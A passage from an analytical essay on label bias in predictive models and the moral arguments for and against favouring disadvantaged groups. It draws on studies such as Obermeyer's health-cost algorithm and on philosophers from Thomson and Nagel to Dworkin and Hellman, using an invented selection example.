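The constraint helps because rejecting everyone in B would now require rejecting everyone in A, the larger group, where the records are correct and the rejections would add many errors. The good data on A therefore corrects for the bad data on B. Sharma and Deshpande later showed that the conditions are exact, so when they don't hold, constrained training settles on a wrong rule.

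Other remedies fail more easily. Suppose that half of each group succeeds, the best rule makes no errors, and half of B's successes are missing from the data. That rule accepts half of A but only a third of the people left in B, so it violates demographic parity. Blum and Stangl also call demographic parity inadequate for wrong labels. That seems too harsh when wrong labels are the only problem, because no one is missing from the data, the best rule still accepts equal shares of both groups, and Sharma and Deshpande's condition for demographic parity reduces to the inequality above.

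Reweighting fails when two errors in the data cancel out in the overall success rate. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in group B succeed, but two-thirds of the failures never enter the data and half the successes are recorded as failures. The records then show 50 successes among 200 people, which is 25%, the same as the true rate. A developer who reweights the data to match the true rate therefore changes nothing, although half of the people the rule ought to accept are wrongly labelled as failures.

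### What happens when the groups really differ

Blum and Stangl argue that equal base rates are realistic in some settings, such as offences that two groups commit at similar rates while police arrest one group far more. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) ran simulations with equal and unequal base rates. They needed data with both true and biased labels, so they generated some and adapted COMPAS, treating its recorded reoffences as the truth and then corrupting them. They trained ordinary classifiers and classifiers that push selection rates towards parity, and scored both kinds against the true labels and against the biased ones.

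The fairer classifiers were more accurate when judged against the true labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. They sometimes looked less accurate when judged against the biased labels, which is the trade-off that most studies report. Wick and colleagues had resampled the COMPAS test data so that both groups reoffended at the same rate. When they left the original gap in place, enforcing parity reduced accuracy at first and improved it only after they had added enough label bias to outweigh the gap.

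They admit that their conclusion comes close to begging the question, since they assume that true outcomes are equal across groups and then find that equal predictions fit those outcomes better. They answer that a classifier that decides at random also gives equal predictions, so equal predictions are not automatically accurate. That is right, but their conclusion still depends mostly on the assumption.

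Their second experiment left many of the protected group's successes out of the training data. Classifiers that enforced parity on those data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. A version that measured parity on a large unlabelled sample of the population treated the two groups almost equally. An organisation that adjusts should therefore set its target using data on the people it will score.

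Real datasets with both biased and unbiased labels are rare. *ABCFair* (2024) used one, on school performance, and found the same reversal. There was a trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels, but both improved together on the unbiased ones. The methods that looked best in the usual comparison did worse on the unbiased labels. The result comes from only one dataset, but researchers didn't add the bias artificially.

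### Reserving a place when the evaluators are biased

Human judgement can be biased in the same way as recorded outcomes. In 2002 the US National Football League adopted the Rooney Rule, which required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job. Critics feared the rule would weaken shortlists. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when the rule improves the shortlist and when it weakens it.

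In their model, a committee picks finalists from *n* majority and *αn* minority applicants. Potential follows the same power law in both groups, with a few people achieving far more than the rest. The chance that someone's potential is at least *t* is *t*^−(1+*δ*), so a smaller *δ* makes very high potential more common. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides each minority applicant's potential by a bias factor *β*. If no minority applicant makes the list, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked finalist with the best minority applicant.

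The arithmetic is simplest for two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks every majority applicant first. The rule then swaps the second-best majority applicant for the best minority one. With many applicants, the first has on average *δ*/(1+*δ*) of the top majority applicant's potential and the second has *α*^(1/(1+*δ*)) of it. The rule raises expected quality if

*α* > (*δ*/(1+*δ*))^(1+*δ*).

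For *δ* = 1 the threshold is one minority applicant for every four majority applicants.

The rule is harder to justify on quality alone when bias is milder, because it takes effect only after the committee has passed over every minority applicant, which is some evidence that they are weaker. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's general formula, with one minority applicant for every two majority applicants and *δ* = 1, the rule improves the shortlist on average only if the bias factor is above about 2.9. If a committee halves its estimates of minority applicants' potential, a bias factor of 2, the rule would make its shortlist slightly weaker on average.

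The rule can also hurt when stars are more extreme. With three minority applicants per ten majority applicants and a tenfold bias, it helps at *δ* = 1 but hurts at *δ* = 0.5. At the lower value, applicants differ so much that the committee often picks a minority star even after a tenfold markdown, so the minority applicants it overlooks tend to be weaker. Like Blum and Stangl, Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the groups have the same underlying ability.

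### Should the model know the group?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that someone who cares about equality should leave the prediction alone and change only how they use it, for example by setting different cutoffs. They also argue that the model should include race as an input, which in their college admissions example can make the outcome both more equal and more efficient.

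Using group membership can make decisions more accurate when the same information predicts different outcomes in different groups. Suppose students in B get less coaching for an entrance test, so that a B student does better at college than an A student with the same score. A model that ignores group membership underrates B students and overrates A students. A model that uses it corrects both errors, and the college admits more students from B and more students who will do well. The correction can also lower a disadvantaged group's ratings, as it would for the credit scores that Bakker and colleagues studied, which overrate Black borrowers. If a lender's model used race to correct those scores, only a separate cutoff for Black borrowers would raise their share of loans.

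The advice also assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. If one group's outcomes are recorded wrongly (label bias), a model that can identify the group learns the error. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this on medical images by marking a random quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. When the group was hard to identify from the images, the models largely recovered, because they learned what disease looks like from the other group's correct labels. The easier the group was to identify, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled patients. Ceccon and colleagues found that once a fifth of the disadvantaged group's successes were mislabelled, leaving the group out of the training data gave better equal opportunity results than including it.

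A small set of trustworthy labels can repair some of the damage from training on biased ones. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied software that classifies breast density in mammograms. The researchers trained it on biased labels, then chose the cutoff using either clean or biased ones. Where the model couldn't tell the subgroups apart, a cutoff chosen on clean labels restored nearly normal results, while one chosen on biased labels cut the detection rate by almost ten percentage points. For small subgroups that the model could identify, detection fell even with the clean cutoff.

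### Changing the outcome instead of the cutoff

The best-documented repair of label bias used no group preference. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the health-care model that used medical spending to stand in for medical need. American health systems use this commercial tool, which does not use race, to choose patients for extra care. The hospital in the study automatically identified the highest-scoring 3% of patients for its programme. The researchers compared the tool's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

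The tool predicted costs fairly. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the programme's cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and worse interactions with the health system.

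The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the outcome.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
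| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained on illness found more illness and less spending, so whether it is more accurate depends on which of the two the programme is meant to find. For a programme that manages chronic disease, that is fairly clearly illness. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on 3.7 million patients nationally, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients at the same risk scores. Switching to an index that combined health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

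This repair requires the data to include a better outcome measure, and people must agree that it is better. Hospitals had diagnoses and laboratory results, and blood pressure doesn't depend on what an insurer paid. But doctors can diagnose only the patients who come in, so a count of chronic conditions may still understate illness among people with poor access to care. An employer whose only record of performance is supervisors' ratings has no other measure to use.

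### Telling faulty records from real gaps

Recorded outcomes alone cannot show whether a gap is real. The invented organisation sees the same 96 successes in B either way, but it loses 6 successes by applying equal opportunity if the gap is real, and none if the records missed one in five of B's successes.

Formulas that appear to estimate the bias rely on the assumption that the groups are equal. Blum and Stangl point out that a developer can infer *ν* by comparing the two groups' success rates. Here that gives 1 − 48/60 = 20%, which is correct if the groups are equal. If the gap is real, the formula still gives 20%, and the developer alters accurate records. Kleinberg and Raghavan's method for estimating a committee's bias from its past hires also assumes equal ability, so its estimate of bias is zero when the committee has hired minority candidates in proportion to their share of applicants.

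The records can rule out some explanations. *How to be Fair?*, by Favier and Calders, describes conditions that observed data must meet if a given type of bias corrupted an originally fair population. In the invented example, if B's successes go unrecorded at the same rate at every score, that rate cannot exceed one in four, because B's high scorers would otherwise succeed more than 100% of the time. B's true base rate would then lie between 48% and 64%. If the rate can vary, there is no such upper limit, since any recorded failure might be a missed success.

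Recent methods for finding label bias also need an extra assumption or extra data, though their creators are often more explicit about it. With *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), the user writes down how the labels went wrong, for example that a loan dataset contains random mistakes and a bias against one group, and the software uses this description in training. The result depends on how accurate the description is, but anyone can read and dispute it.

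*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool that compares several candidate outcomes and picks the one that distorts the groups' results least. A test on the health-cost problem used a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. The tool works only if the data include alternative outcomes and at least one of them is sound.

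Two methods from 2026 look for the wrong labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) traces a model's wrong predictions back to the training cases that contributed most to them. This requires test cases whose true outcome is known, so that wrong predictions can be identified. The paper also states that constraints on predictions cannot address errors in labels, which is too sweeping given Blum and Stangl's theorem. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* estimates errors from the observed labels alone, by looking for systematic disagreement between a model's confident predictions and the labels. That can work when the model has learned the right pattern from correctly labelled cases. If the model has learned the bias, its predictions will agree with the false labels and the method will detect few errors.

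Outside evidence, such as a fresh review of a random sample of old decisions or a survey that doesn't depend on arrests or supervisors, is more convincing than any of these. It is rarely conclusive, so organisations have to act on probabilities. Suppose the invented organisation believes that its records are either accurate or missed 24 successes among B's middle scorers. Equal opportunity loses 6 successes in the first case and gains 10 in the second, so it improves expected accuracy if the second has a probability above 37.5%. If the evidence instead suggests that the records missed successes evenly, and at most one in five, the adjustment at best breaks even, and the argument for it has to rest on moral claims that hold even when the gap is real.

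## What justifies favouring the disadvantaged group?

If outside evidence shows that the invented organisation's records are accurate, then equal opportunity really does reduce its expected successes by 6. Supporters of the adjustment then need to justify both accepting that loss and giving the 40 reallocated places to members of B in particular.

Some philosophers avoid this drawback by limiting the preference to ties. Chalson and Willoughby (2026), in *On Using Affirmative Action as a Tiebreaker*, advise selectors to find the candidates who, as far as anyone can tell, are equally competent and better than the rest, and then to prefer members of historically marginalised groups among them. If the organisation had only 400 places for its 440 high scorers, a lottery would give B about 36 places and the tiebreaker would give it 40, but neither would give any to B's middle scorers.

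*Using Affirmative Action as a Tiebreaker* (2026) argues that ties are much more common than people think, because selection criteria are often crude. The first American astronaut programme accepted only jet test pilots, which excluded all women at the time. It also required a degree, but two of the seven men it chose did not have one. The invented model, however, distinguishes a 75% chance of success from a 60% one, so its high and middle scorers are not tied. Even in a real tie, someone has to explain why a preference is better than a lottery.

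### Compensation for past wrongs

In *Preferential Hiring* (1973), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preference for women and Black candidates in university jobs as a way of making amends for discrimination. She confined the defence to equally qualified candidates but suggested that it could extend further. The general form of the argument is:

1. Anyone who suffers a wrong has a claim to compensation.
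2. Members of B have suffered wrongs, such as discrimination and bad schooling, that lowered their chance of a place.
3. A place is suitable compensation for a lost chance of one.
4. So the organisation should favour members of B.

Sher, in *Justifying Reverse Discrimination in Employment* (1975), asked when past discrimination could justify hiring someone other than the best-qualified applicant. His answer, which supports the third premise, is that discrimination often leaves people less able to compete on equal terms, and preferring them in hiring makes up for that particular loss.

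This suggests a way to calculate the size of the adjustment. Suppose that without past injustice B's scores would have followed the same pattern as A's. Then 100 of B's 200 applicants would have scored high, rather than 40. A lottery for the 440 places among these 100 and A's 400 high scorers would have given B 88 places, the same number it gets under demographic parity. If injustice explains only half of the shortfall, B would have had 70 high scorers and about 66 places, so compensation supports about 26 extra places instead of 48.

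Ho and Xiang draw a similar lesson from American court cases about public contracts, that the correction should match the size of the historical discrimination. It is hard to estimate how much of a gap discrimination caused. Xiang argues in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that causal methods can help separate the sources of a disparity. Such estimates can fall short, as Bakker and colleagues found when they studied the racial gap in credit.

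The standard objection is that the people who benefit may not be the victims. In the example, all 40 extra places go to B's middle scorers, and none go to the 100 low scorers, who may have had the worst schools. The philosopher Bernard Boxill answered in the 1970s that someone who has lost one leg may be better qualified for a job, and deserve less compensation, than someone who has lost two, but it doesn't follow that the first person deserves none.

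If injustice lowered nobody by more than one score band, the places go to exactly the right people. It follows that, without injustice, all 60 of B's middle scorers would have scored high and 50 of its low scorers would have scored in the middle. Those 50 would still not have got a place, because high scorers would have filled all 440. But if injustice lowered some people by two bands, the adjustment misses them and helps some people whose scores injustice did not lower.

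Group membership is also a crude proxy for having suffered injustice. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, gives the example of a wealthy, recent African immigrant to the United States who has suffered little racial injustice there. The usual reply is that checking each person's history costs too much. This reply is weaker for an organisation that already holds detailed files, since it could use information about schools or family income instead of group membership.

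In *Justice for the Past* (2004), Kershnar objects to compensation for slavery. He argues that the victims and wrongdoers are long dead, and that slavery can't have made people alive today worse off, because they would not exist if history had gone differently. One reply is that the victims' descendants inherited an unpaid debt. For most algorithmic decisions, a simpler reply is that many of the relevant wrongs, such as underfunded schools, happened to the applicants themselves.

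The organisation making the adjustment may also not have committed the wrong being compensated for. The Black Manifesto of 1969, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations*, demanded $500 million from white churches and synagogues on the ground that churches had helped white Americans profit from slavery and discrimination. A firm that uses a hiring model may have no such history. Defenders of the adjustment can argue that society as a whole owes the debt and that organisations distribute society's benefits. This argument is stronger for a public university than for a private firm.

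Even if group B is owed compensation, places are an odd way to provide it. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson observes that equal cash payments to every member of the group, or larger ones to its worst-off members, would be better rough compensation. The adjustment, by contrast, reaches only 40 of B's 200 applicants. Compensation therefore supports the adjustment best where applicants have lost a chance at this kind of place, and that support would end once applicants no longer arrive with that loss.

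### A fairer distribution

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends preference for disadvantaged groups without relying on who wronged whom. In *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973), he starts from the fact that removing explicit barriers against women and Black people did not give them equal opportunity. Society still attaches very different rewards to different abilities, and people have unequal chances to develop those abilities. If this way of distributing rewards is already unjust, then departing from it to reduce a serious inequality is not seriously unjust. Nagel concludes that justice permits the preference but does not require it.

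The invented organisation may therefore give up 6 successes, but Nagel's premises don't determine whether it should give up 6, 2 or 20. It would have to weigh the value of a less unequal distribution against the 0.15 successes it loses for every place it moves. *Nonideal Justice, Fairness, and Affirmative Action* offers one standard. It builds on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls and defends affirmative action on the ground that the policy makes certain people better able to exercise their basic liberties. On that view, the value of moving a place depends on how much freedom it brings to the person who gets it, and the case for favouring the group weakens as its members come to enjoy those liberties as fully as others do.

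The aim of helping the worse off does not obviously justify considering race or sex. Eidelson agrees that people should avoid further burdening those who are already worse off through no fault of their own, but this concern covers disadvantage of every kind. An employer might serve it better by hiring the strongest candidates and spending the savings on the very poor, who seldom have the borderline qualifications needed to benefit from a lower cutoff.

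Whether class or neighbourhood is a better basis for preference depends on the aim. Suppose 36 of B's 60 middle scorers and 40 of A's 200 live in poor neighbourhoods, and the organisation draws lots among these 76 people for the 40 places. B gets about 19 places and A about 21, and the organisation loses the same 6 successes. All the places go to people from poor neighbourhoods, which is an improvement if the aim is to address poverty. If the aim is to close the gap between the groups, this rule does less than half as much as preference by group.

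Research on housing suggests the same trade-off. Some American lenders run special purpose credit programmes for people whom lenders have underserved. *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* (So and D'Ignazio, 2023) estimates with a predictive model that programmes which select people by race would be two to three times as effective at closing the racial gap in housing wealth as other existing kinds, if they were available nationally. Supporters of race-conscious programmes still have to explain why the racial gap matters in addition to poverty.

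### Breaking the pattern

Anderson and Eidelson justify favouring the disadvantaged group by the future effects of doing so, rather than by past injustice. They argue that inequality does extra harm when it follows race or another visible characteristic. Selecting people by accurate predictions keeps that pattern in place, while giving more places to members of the disadvantaged group weakens it. An organisation therefore has a reason to favour the group even if its predictions are accurate and it has wronged nobody.

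Eidelson describes several ways in which the pattern does harm. If race correlates with skill, employers have an incentive to use race as a shortcut for judging skill. People who expect to be rejected because of their race then have less reason to acquire skills, which strengthens the correlation. In segregated neighbourhoods and social networks, one person's failure also reduces what friends and relatives can offer each other. Stigma then makes the public less sympathetic, which Eidelson illustrates by contrasting the American response to crack in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

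He also argues that prediction makes the pattern worse than the real differences in performance would. Members of the advantaged group are the most likely to look like past successes, so disadvantaged applicants who would succeed are harder to spot. In the invented figures, B has 96 of the 576 applicants who would succeed, or one in six. If the organisation knew who those 576 people were and drew lots among them, B would get about 73 places, whereas choosing the high scorers gives it 40.

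This argument avoids the objection that the people who benefit may not be the people who were harmed. Anderson sees the people selected as helping to dismantle the causes of racial injustice, so it doesn't matter whether each of them has suffered from it. A wealthy immigrant can challenge a stereotype as well as anyone. It also doesn't matter whether the organisation caused the gap. Eidelson adds that the case would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently.

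The argument depends on the preference actually working. Eidelson describes a bank that relaxes its criteria and makes more loans to Black applicants, many of whom default and end up worse off than if they had never borrowed. He accepts that the original criteria may then be better, despite the larger disparity. In the invented example, 24 of the 40 additional people from B succeed and 16 fail. If these were loans, and a default hurt a borrower more than one and a half times as much as a successful loan helped, the change would harm B overall. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has criticised Anderson's claims about what integration can achieve.

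The argument does not imply any particular number of places. A few successful people might be enough to change expectations in one workplace, while 88 places might change nothing in another. The premises also give no reason to stop at demographic parity if most other organisations still select few people from B. The preference would end when group membership no longer helped to predict who gets ahead, which could take generations.

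### Acting on the effects of an injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that people and institutions have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. They compound it when they take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for action and so make the victim's harm worse.

One of her examples is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer has a financial reason to charge Amy more. If it does, the abuse harms her a second time, through a higher premium. In another example, Aliyah went to schools that received an unjustly small share of public money, and she lacks the skills employers want. An employer who turns her down for that reason compounds the injustice, even though its data about her skills are accurate.

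Hellman's argument therefore applies even to a firm that did nothing wrong in the past. She agrees that the state bears more responsibility than the employer for Aliyah's position, but argues that the employer chooses its hiring criteria and must answer for their effects. Even without proof, good evidence that injustice caused the poor skills is enough to give the employer a reason to act, and that reason grows stronger as the evidence does.

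The duty is only one reason among others, such as the employer's good reason to want skilled staff. Hellman accepts that it may make a difference only "at the margins", for candidates slightly below their competitors. Whether a 60% chance of success is only slightly below 75% is a matter of judgement, but a 30% chance is clearly much further below. Her principle could support moving some of B's middle scorers ahead of A's high scorers, but it would do nothing for B's low scorers. It also applies to individuals, so an applicant from A who went to a school like Aliyah's has the same claim, and one from B who went to an excellent school may have none. The organisation would use group membership only where it lacked better information about what had happened to each person, and would stop when injustice no longer explained the low scores.

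Eidelson doubts that the duty exists. He imagines a state that, before deciding on early release, gives prisoners a personality test for a tendency to violence, which child abuse can increase. A prisoner who fails because of childhood abuse has suffered twice, but the state has taken no interest in the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes to others who are equally badly off, no more responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. He suggests that the conduct in Hellman's examples seems wrong for other reasons, because the people affected are already badly off and an insurer that prices abuse into its premiums appears to accept the abuse.

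Hellman replied that compounding injustice is wrong in itself, and that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen takes a position closer to Eidelson's, arguing that Hellman's duty appeals to people partly because they confuse it with a different duty.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, try to explain why some uses of accurate evidence seem worse than others. They compare two systems that send police to the same minority neighbourhoods. One predicts crime from past records, and the other responds to crimes recorded by evenly distributed cameras. Injustice helped to cause the crime in both cases, so Hellman's principle counts against both systems, yet the predictive system seems less fair. They argue that a camera would still identify offenders in a just society, whereas records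 of past crime would often stop being predictive without segregation and poverty. They propose asking whether evidence would still be informative if the injustice had never happened. If it wouldn't, decision-makers should be more cautious about using it to impose burdens, and have an extra reason to use it to offer help.

Their medical examples apply this to scarce places. Injustice may have made diabetes more common in a poor community, but if diabetes makes a drug less effective, it would do so in any society. Unstable housing may also predict poor results, because patients miss appointments or can't store their medicine. That link would disappear in a fairer society, and the hospital can break it now by offering transport or housing support.

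Aliyah's missing skills resemble diabetes. If the job needs them, they would predict performance in a just society too, so the test gives her no claim to a lower cutoff. The prediction would be more suspect if B's middle scorers did worse because they lived far from work and had no reliable transport. But then it would be better to select them and pay for their transport, which may also raise their success rate. Loi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe a world without injustice, so the answer depends on theories about why a prediction works. Still, their test shows that Hellman's argument is least convincing when the gap consists of real differences in necessary skills, and in that case accuracy doesn't justify the adjustment either.

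### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Reparation* that designers should build models that redirect resources to people whom society has disadvantaged, instead of aiming for fairness between groups. They argue that fairness methods assume a society that already rewards merit, an assumption they call "algorithmic idealism". They believe that no model can be neutral because models learn from an unequal society, and that every model will reduce inequality, preserve it or make it worse.

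They apply this to the hiring tool that Amazon abandoned. A reparative version would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and might lower scores for traits stereotypically associated with white men. It would also adjust for combinations of characteristics such as sex, race, age and disability. They argue that if Amazon could not build such a tool, it should not use machine learning in hiring at all. In criminal justice, a reparative model might set a higher threshold of predicted risk for a court to treat a Black defendant as dangerous.

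Legal claims for reparations usually need an identifiable wrongdoer and victim. *Algorithmic Reparation* rejects that requirement because racism and sexism work through many institutions at once, often without one person to blame. That is a reasonable description of the problem, but dropping the requirement removes the usual way of deciding how much anyone owes. The article gives no formula for the size of a score increase and no date or condition for ending it, so designers would have to take a target from one of the other arguments. Davis and Williams (2026) have since developed the case for repair and redress at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness*.

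Davis and colleagues expected resistance from people who think society is already a meritocracy. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, surveyed 1,193 people in two experiments. In hiring, liberals rated an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups as highly as one that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated it as badly as one that favoured privileged groups. On bail decisions, people divided by race instead. The researchers trace much of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust did not change their views of the algorithms, so stating that injustice as a premise may not be enough to persuade people who reject it.

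Housing is the most developed application of the reparative approach, perhaps because it offers something to measure. In *Beyond Fairness*, Lohia and colleagues (2022) object that researchers usually examine one decision, such as a mortgage approval, as though everyone in the data had been treated fairly until then. American lenders avoided Black neighbourhoods, property deeds barred Black buyers, and some lenders later offered Black borrowers loans on exploitative terms. A reparative programme could aim to close the remaining gap in housing wealth and end once it had done so.

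*Redress and worldmaking* (Zhang, 2023) notes that philosophers dispute what reparations are, and people disagree about whether closing that gap would count. If reparations are redress for particular losses, a programme could end once it had paid for them. If they mean building a fairer society, paying past victims would not be enough while the housing system kept producing new victims.

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) also favours active remedies, but argues that policymakers must change the structure of the decision as well as the approval rule. A tenant can face an eviction filing after a single missed payment, and eviction can damage health, employment and the chance of finding another home. Some of the risk a model predicts therefore comes from the rules themselves, and a policy that makes affordable housing easier to find can lower the risk for everyone.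 Similarly, if training or other support in the invented organisation raised the success rate of B's middle scorers from 60% to 75%, the 40 exchanges would not reduce the number of successes, though the organisation would have to pay for the support.

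## Does the adjustment wrong the people it passes over?

Even if all the arguments for favouring group B are sound, the adjustment could still be wrong if it violates a claim that someone in A has. Suppose the records are accurate and the organisation adopts demographic parity. It turns away 48 of A's high scorers, each with a 75% chance of success, and in their place takes 48 of B's middle scorers, each with a 60% chance. In the 1970s, when American universities began to favour women and minorities in hiring and admissions, philosophers worked out most of the objections that the rejected applicants could raise.

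### The best qualified applicant

The philosopher Alan Goldman argued that the most competent applicant has a right to an open position. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001) explains, he thought rational people would agree to fill positions by competence, because this lets people succeed through productive effort and everyone gains when capable people do the work.

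Goldman also limited the right. The rule exists partly to secure equal opportunity, so applying it strictly where opportunities are already unequal can make the injustice worse. He therefore accepted temporary departures from it that would make later competition fairer. On this view the 48 have no complaint against a preference that equalises opportunities and then ends, but they do have one if it runs indefinitely or achieves nothing.

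Displaced applicants' claim to be the most competent is also weaker than it looks, because a score only estimates the chance of success. If one displaced applicant and one replacement are picked at random, there is a 30% chance that only the displaced applicant would succeed and a 15% chance that only the replacement would. In the other 55% of cases, both would succeed or both would fail. Displaced applicants can therefore truthfully say that they were more likely to succeed, but not that they would have done the job better.

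Nagel goes further, arguing that society already rewards abilities unjustly. This implies that a better score does not show that someone deserves a better income. The philosopher James Rachels similarly wrote that some white applicants had better credentials only because they had not faced the obstacles that Black applicants had.

These replies weaken the claim that the 48 deserve the rewards of a place, but they don't address the harm to people who depend on the work being done well. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in The New York Review of Books that law schools rightly select for intelligence because the community is better off with intelligent lawyers, not because clever people have a right to a reward. If Dworkin is right, the main harm from the adjustment is the 7.2 lost successes, and much of it may fall on clients or patients. A lower cutoff for surgeons would need a stronger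 justification than one for sales trainees.

The claim of the best qualified disappears if the records are inaccurate enough. If they missed one in five of B's successes, evenly across scores, B's middle scorers are as likely to succeed as the 48. Once B's 40 high scorers had their places, a fair lottery for the other 400 places would include A's 400 high scorers and B's 60 middle scorers. It would displace about 52 people from A, slightly more than demographic parity does. Nobody has a claim to an advantage that comes from a recording error, even if they had no part in making it. Kim builds a legal argument on the same idea.

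This reply applies only to the part of the gap that the error explains. If the records missed one in ten of B's successes, B's middle scorers would succeed 67% of the time, and the 48 would still be more likely to succeed. An organisation that gives this reply owes the displaced applicants outside evidence of how large the error is.

### A right to equal treatment

Three philosophers objected on principle rather than on grounds of competence. Lisa Newton argued in 1973 that favouring women and Black applicants repeats the injustice of segregation, because both violate the equality that defines citizenship. Robert Simon defended each applicant's right to equal consideration. Carl Cohen accepted that the aims might be very important but held that they could not make the means permissible. Showing that the adjustment works doesn't answer this objection, because a right protects nobody if it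 can be overridden whenever doing so would do some good.

In the example, every high scorer from B gets a place, while a high scorer from A has an 88% chance of one. The gap is wider among middle scorers, where most from B get places and none from A do. Although A's middle scorers are not among the 48 displaced applicants, they have at least as strong an objection to this unequal treatment.

In reply, Dworkin distinguishes two rights. Equal treatment means receiving the same share of something, as each voter has one vote. Treatment as an equal means receiving the same concern and respect as anyone else, and he considers this second right more basic. He imagines a parent with one remaining dose of a drug and two children with the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the dose would give the children equal treatment but would not show them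 equal concern.

Dworkin discussed the case of Marco DeFunis, whom the University of Washington Law School rejected although it would have admitted a minority applicant with the same record. In Dworkin's view, DeFunis had no right to a place just because others got one, but he did have a right to have the school take his interests as seriously as anyone else's when it chose its standards. Dworkin argued that every standard disadvantages someone, as selecting for intelligence disadvantages less intelligent applicants. The school may accept that loss if the community gains more and no policy without a comparable disadvantage would achieve roughly the same gain.

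The last condition matters for the 48. Dworkin imagines a law school that picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double tuition to fund scholarships. This violates their rights, because the school could have spread the cost among everyone able to pay. The 48 are uncomfortably similar to those students, since the organisation also picks them by lot, from 400 people with the same score. Unlike a bill, a place cannot be divided, but the organisation may be able to create more places or offer the displaced applicants the next vacancies. Dworkin's condition gives it a reason to try those things before it refuses anyone.

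Weighing gains against losses might seem to justify segregation too. Dworkin raised this objection himself, using the case of Heman Sweatt, whom the University of Texas Law School rejected in the 1940s because he was Black. Texas could have argued that local firms would not hire Black lawyers, or that alumni would stop giving money. Dworkin answered that excluding Black applicants would bring such gains only because other people were prejudiced, and that a state that shows equal concern may not count prejudice in favour of a policy. DeFunis was not passed over out of contempt for his group, and neither are the 48.

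Cohen disagreed, and so did several readers when Dworkin made a similar argument about Allan Bakke, a white applicant. A Californian medical school had rejected Bakke while reserving 16 of its 100 places for minorities. John Robertson argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that excluding people on irrelevant grounds injures their dignity as individuals, even if nobody despises their group. Dworkin agreed that the right belongs to individuals, but denied that race was irrelevant. He argued that strength would become relevant to medical admissions if a new treatment needed strong doctors, and that race was likewise relevant as long as Black doctors could serve some communities better and the country needed to reduce its racial divisions.

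This shows that race or sex can be relevant to a decision, but not that they always are. In the invented example the scores are equally accurate for both groups, so knowing a person's group does not help predict whether they will succeed, beyond what their score already shows. The organisation has to name and defend some other aim that considering group membership would serve, such as breaking a pattern of inequality.

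Dworkin's reply is also weaker outside competitions for places. He accepted that people may have a right to equal treatment in elementary schooling, because someone denied it is unlikely to lead a useful life. Freedom before trial seems at least as important. If a court detains white defendants from a 10% risk of violence but Black defendants only from 20%, a white defendant with a 15% risk goes to jail while a Black defendant with the same risk goes home. It is much harder to tell the white defendant that the community's gain outweighs the loss.

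### Judging people as individuals

A displaced applicant may object less to the result than to having group membership decide it. Louis Schwartz, a law professor who supported other forms of affirmative action, objected to Dworkin that the admissions rule in Bakke's case relied on group membership even where membership had nothing to do with the rule's purpose. The medical school's reserved places were closed to a white applicant who had studied Black history, raised Black children and promised to practise in a Black community, but open to a Black applicant with no interest in any of this.

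The usual reply is that scores also judge people by group averages. A 75% score means that three in four people with similar files succeeded. The unadjusted rule refuses all 200 of A's middle scorers because 80 of them would fail, although the other 120 would succeed. An applicant who benefits from one group average therefore has little basis for objecting to the use of group averages in general.

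But this reply proves less than it seems to. Morton Weinfeld, another of Dworkin's correspondents, agreed that people always sort one another into categories but denied that this makes all categories equal. Nobody thinks it unjust to choose tall basketball players, he argued, but race is different because of its history of oppression and because it has no intrinsic connection with ability. Dworkin answered that consensus is a poor guide to which traits are relevant, since people once agreed that Black players did not belong in major league baseball.

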